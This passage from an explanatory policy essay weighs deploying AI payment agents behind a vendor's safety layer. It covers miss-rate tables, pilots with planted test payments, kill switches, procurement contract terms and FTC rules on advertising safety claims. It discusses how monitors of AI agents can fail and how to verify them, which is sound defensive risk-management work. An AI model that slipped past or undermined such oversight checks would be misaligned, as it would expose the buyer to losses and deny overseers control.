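The layer's miss rate could be as high as 0.15% if the vendor's 2,000 clean cases were independent, or about 1.6% if they came from 40 templates. The board might also consider 5%, its own allowance for invoices unlike any in the test. The buyer's agents make 100 harmful attempts a month, so these rates give about 0.15, 1.6 and 5 missed actions. The payment caps and supplier list alone let through ten of those attempts. The table assumes the worst case, in which every action the layer misses is one of those ten.

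| Set-up | Misses a month | Loss at $1,000 each | Loss at $20,000 each | Loss at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and supplier list only | 10 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| With a layer that misses 0.15% | 0.15 | $150 | $3,000 | $75,000 |
| With a layer that misses 1.6% | 1.6 | $1,600 | $32,000 | $800,000 |
| With a layer that misses 5% | 5 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Pilot of 10,000 actions, layer misses 5% | 0.05 | $50 | $1,000 | $25,000 |

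Suppose the board will accept an expected loss of at most $40,000 a month. If each miss costs $1,000, the agents could work at full volume without the layer and stay within that limit, so the board only has to decide whether the layer saves more than it costs.

If each miss costs $20,000, the decision depends on the layer's miss rate. Full deployment with the layer is acceptable if it misses less than 2% of harmful cases, so a rate of 1.6% would be acceptable but 5% would not. Without the layer, the agents would have to stay below 200,000 actions a month. Testing the layer on 149 new, independent harmful cases without a miss would establish that its rate is below 2%. The board should wait for that short test, but it doesn't need all 10,510 cases.

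At $500,000 per miss, even the vendor's claimed miss rate of 0.1% would cost $50,000 a month, so confirming the claim wouldn't justify full deployment. The board would instead have to reduce the amount at stake. If the bank refused any agent payment above $5,000, and no other kind of miss cost more, a 5% miss rate would cost at most $25,000 a month at full volume. That figure would be too low if fraudsters split large thefts into small payments.

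The board can also use this comparison to judge what more evidence is worth. Even a rigorous test has no value for the decision if its result couldn't change that decision. Srivastava calculates the value of perfect information and treats it as the upper limit on what a pilot could be worth.

Srivastava also keeps expected savings out of the loss check, so that high profits can't offset a loss above the limit. In an invented example about refunds, the loss under the most profitable safeguard exceeded the limit by 11%. Cutting volume from 1,644 to 1,400 refunds a day brought the loss within the limit and kept most of the profit.

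A company that couldn't survive a single expensive miss shouldn't rely on the average loss. In the pilot in the last row of the table, misses that cost $500,000 each add only $25,000 a month to the average loss, but there is a 45% chance of at least one within a year.

The formula also fails when a fraudster finds a gap and keeps using it. For fraud, the board should work out the most the bank could lose before somebody notices. If the bank limits the agents to $20,000 a day and staff check the accounts every three days, it could lose about $60,000. A limit enforced by the bank works even against attacks nobody has thought of, whereas safety cases, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, become less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model.

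### Why a small pilot learns slowly

A pilot limited to 10,000 actions a month cuts the expected misses a hundredfold, to 0.0015, 0.016 or 0.05 a month, because the agents make fewer payments, though each is as risky as before. The pilot also produces less evidence, because the agents will propose only about one harmful action a month.

In six months without a loss, the layer would have faced about six harmful actions. A layer that misses 17% of harmful actions would have about a one in three chance of stopping all six. The caps and supplier list would also have stopped most of the six by themselves, so the layer might not be the reason there was no loss.

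In Srivastava's refund example, a pilot with 300 refunds a day stayed within the loss limit without a safeguard. At the planned 1,644 a day, staying within the limit would have required stopping about 75% of the bad refunds, but the proposed safeguard could stop only about 31%. Srivastava therefore counts evidence for a safeguard only if it applies at the volume being considered.

Planting harmful payments among the real ones is much faster than waiting for harmful ones to occur. If the layer stops 59 planted payments out of 59, the board can be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of payments like those. The pilot would take about five years to produce 59 harmful actions naturally. The planted payments should go to accounts the buyer owns, so that a miss loses no money. The board can use the pilot's ordinary traffic to measure how often real harmful actions occur and how many genuine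 payments the layer blocks, since the planted payments can't show either.

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that a new type of car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as the average US driver. Strong evidence gathered before road testing could reduce this to 69 million miles.

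Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest calculation of how much further a system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this the "confidence horizon". Safe operation extends it, but a higher volume of actions uses it up faster. If the payments record justified another 100,000 actions, they would last ten months at the pilot's volume of 10,000 a month, but only one month at 100,000.

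Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would accept some uncertainty at launch if the expected safety is acceptable and feedback after launch quickly reduces the uncertainty. A payments pilot meets the second condition only if someone looks for wrong payments that the safeguards missed. Supplier complaints may take weeks to reveal one, so staff should compare payments with invoices every week.

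Deploying in stages also makes it easier to reverse the decision. If a person needs two minutes per action, two employees could take over the pilot's 10,000 actions a month, but a million actions would take about 200 employees. Before each increase, the board should check that the organization could still operate with the agents turned off.

### Terms for a provisional decision

OMB, the White House budget office, set rules in April 2025 for US agencies' use of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The rules exempt pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, the agency must still apply the safeguards and let people opt out. The buyer could likewise let suppliers choose to have a clerk handle their invoices.

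For AI beyond the pilot stage, an independent reviewer inside the agency comments on its impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which concerns the release of model weights, recommends that a decision memo name its time horizon, the evidence behind its rates and what would reopen the decision. Combining these ideas, the board might write:

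> From 1 March to 31 August, the agents may take up to 10,000 actions a month on invoices from existing suppliers. We assume that a miss costs $20,000 and that the layer misses up to 5% of harmful actions, which gives an expected loss of up to $1,000 a month. No test has confirmed the 5% figure. We will consider a higher volume once the layer has stopped 149 out of 149 new harmful cases. We will reopen this decision after any miss or any change to the layer or the agents' model. The finance director has read the reviewer's full report and accepts the risk.

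The contract with the vendor then has to make this decision workable:

| Term | For the payments layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | The buyer keeps its payment caps and supplier list, and the bank enforces a daily limit |
| Incident reporting | The vendor reports a miss at any customer within 72 hours, without naming the customer |
| Re-testing | The buyer may test the live layer at any time with cases the vendor hasn't seen |
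| Changes | The vendor announces every new version, and volume returns to the pilot level if the change voids part of the opinion |
| Switching off | Two named employees can stop all agent payments within five minutes without the vendor's help |

Some of these terms have precedents in US government purchasing. A second OMB memo requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed a contract clause that would require notice of incidents within 72 hours and pass duties on to subcontractors, according to PubKGroup. GSA first published the clause in March 2026 and issued a revised proposal on 17 June, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic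 Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports.

The contract can use OMB's definition of a "significant modification" to specify which changes void an opinion. That definition covers any update to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that changes the application's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A new model in the buyer's agents could qualify even if the vendor's layer stays the same. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate how well a safety monitor works for a particular self-driving car independently of that car. A new agent may make mistakes that the layer has never had to catch.

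The buyer should also agree in advance on when to end the arrangement permanently. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, from ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, defines decommissioning to include the measurements and thresholds that might lead to a system's retirement. For this buyer, the threshold might be two misses in any three months of the pilot. Even a layer that missed 5% would have only about a 1% chance of two misses in a given three months, so reaching the threshold would be strong evidence that the layer is worse than the board assumed.

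The employees who can switch the agents off should practise doing so every quarter. If the layer stops working, payments should wait in a queue rather than go through unchecked.

### What the vendor may say in public

In the United States, under a policy dating from the 1980s, the FTC requires a vendor to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before advertising it. How much evidence that takes depends on factors including the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. A vendor that writes "tests prove" needs at least as much support as the phrase implies.

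The standard is higher for safety claims. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about a product's safety features. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession. Misrepresenting the level or type of evidence is unlawful in itself.

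The vendor advertised a 99.9% catch rate on evidence that supported 99.85% at best. If the larger test later confirmed 99.9%, the FTC might not bring a case or might seek a narrower order, but the vendor would still have lacked proof when it made the claim.

These rules apply even though the vendor's customers are businesses. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) notes that many of the FTC's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims concern marketing to other companies. The FTC has also charged suppliers of deceptive sales material that others then used. Fleischaker advises companies to keep the test records that support a claim from the time they make it. If the buyer tells its clients that a safety layer protects their payments, it needs its own basis for that claim.

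The evidence needed to support an AI performance claim is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), on the Workado case, described the standards as still in development. Under a policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026, ordinary AI mistakes would not by themselves break the law, but overstating how rarely a system makes them could be deceptive, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It is seeking marketing materials and documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The subpoenas aren't a finding against either company.

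A vendor that has been through a review will want to mention it. No legal definition separates the usual phrases, and the FTC considers what an advertisement actually communicates, including what it implies:

| Phrase | What customers will probably understand | What the vendor should have |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed by" | Outsiders examined the layer and found nothing seriously wrong | A favourable opinion, with its scope and assurance level next to the phrase |
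| "Tested by" | Outsiders ran the tests and the layer did well | The version, the number of cases and the number of misses |
| "Certified by" | The layer meets written requirements | The requirements, a third party qualified to judge them and a certificate that is still valid |

After an adverse opinion, or none, "independently reviewed" would be true but misleading. The vendor can't call its layer certified, because its index has no such requirements to meet. An industry seal wouldn't settle the matter either, since the FTC makes its own judgement whatever a self-regulatory group has decided. If the reviewer gave no opinion, the vendor could still publish this:

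> An independent reviewer tested the February version on 2,000 harmful invoice payments, and it missed three. The reviewer expressed no opinion on our claim of 99.9%.

### Who should have to prove what

Vendors and their critics disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the US government, objected that unnecessarily burdensome terms in GSA's March draft could drive companies out of the market and leave government "less, not more, secure". GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* adds that small businesses building on a commercial AI platform may struggle to report every change when its owner updates it often.

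The Coalition's members would have to comply with the terms, and many of its objections concern other matters, such as intellectual property. But delay does cost money if a buyer is already running its agents at full volume under caps alone. A layer that misses 1.6% would prevent at least eight of the ten harmful actions that now get through each month. At $20,000 per harmful action, each month of waiting costs that buyer more than $160,000.

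The FTC has become more wary of burdening developers. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* quotes the FTC chairman's warning that banning a tool because someone might misuse it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". This argument against bans doesn't excuse a vendor from proving what it advertises, and the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do.

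ForHumanity wants buyers to "hold vendors to a higher standard" through specifications, requirements and contract terms. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked in other industries. They want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

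An untested safeguard can also do harm by leading people to take more risks. If the buyer dropped its payment caps because it trusted the layer, and the layer missed 17% of harmful actions, 17 harmful actions a month would get through instead of ten. If the buyer kept the caps but let the agents do ten times as much work, a layer that missed 5% could let through 50 a month. The Nimrod's long record of safe flights encouraged similar overconfidence.

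Each side is right about a different decision. Adding the layer while keeping every other safeguard can do little harm beyond wrongly blocking some payments, so a buyer can try it on modest evidence, and a small vendor doesn't need a test of 10,510 cases to get its first customer. The vendor should have to prove much more before the buyer removes a safeguard or raises the volume. That may happen soon, since many buyers will want the layer so that they can employ fewer clerks. Announcing each new version costs a small vendor little. Re-testing is expensive, but the contract can limit it to changes that would make the earlier results misleading.
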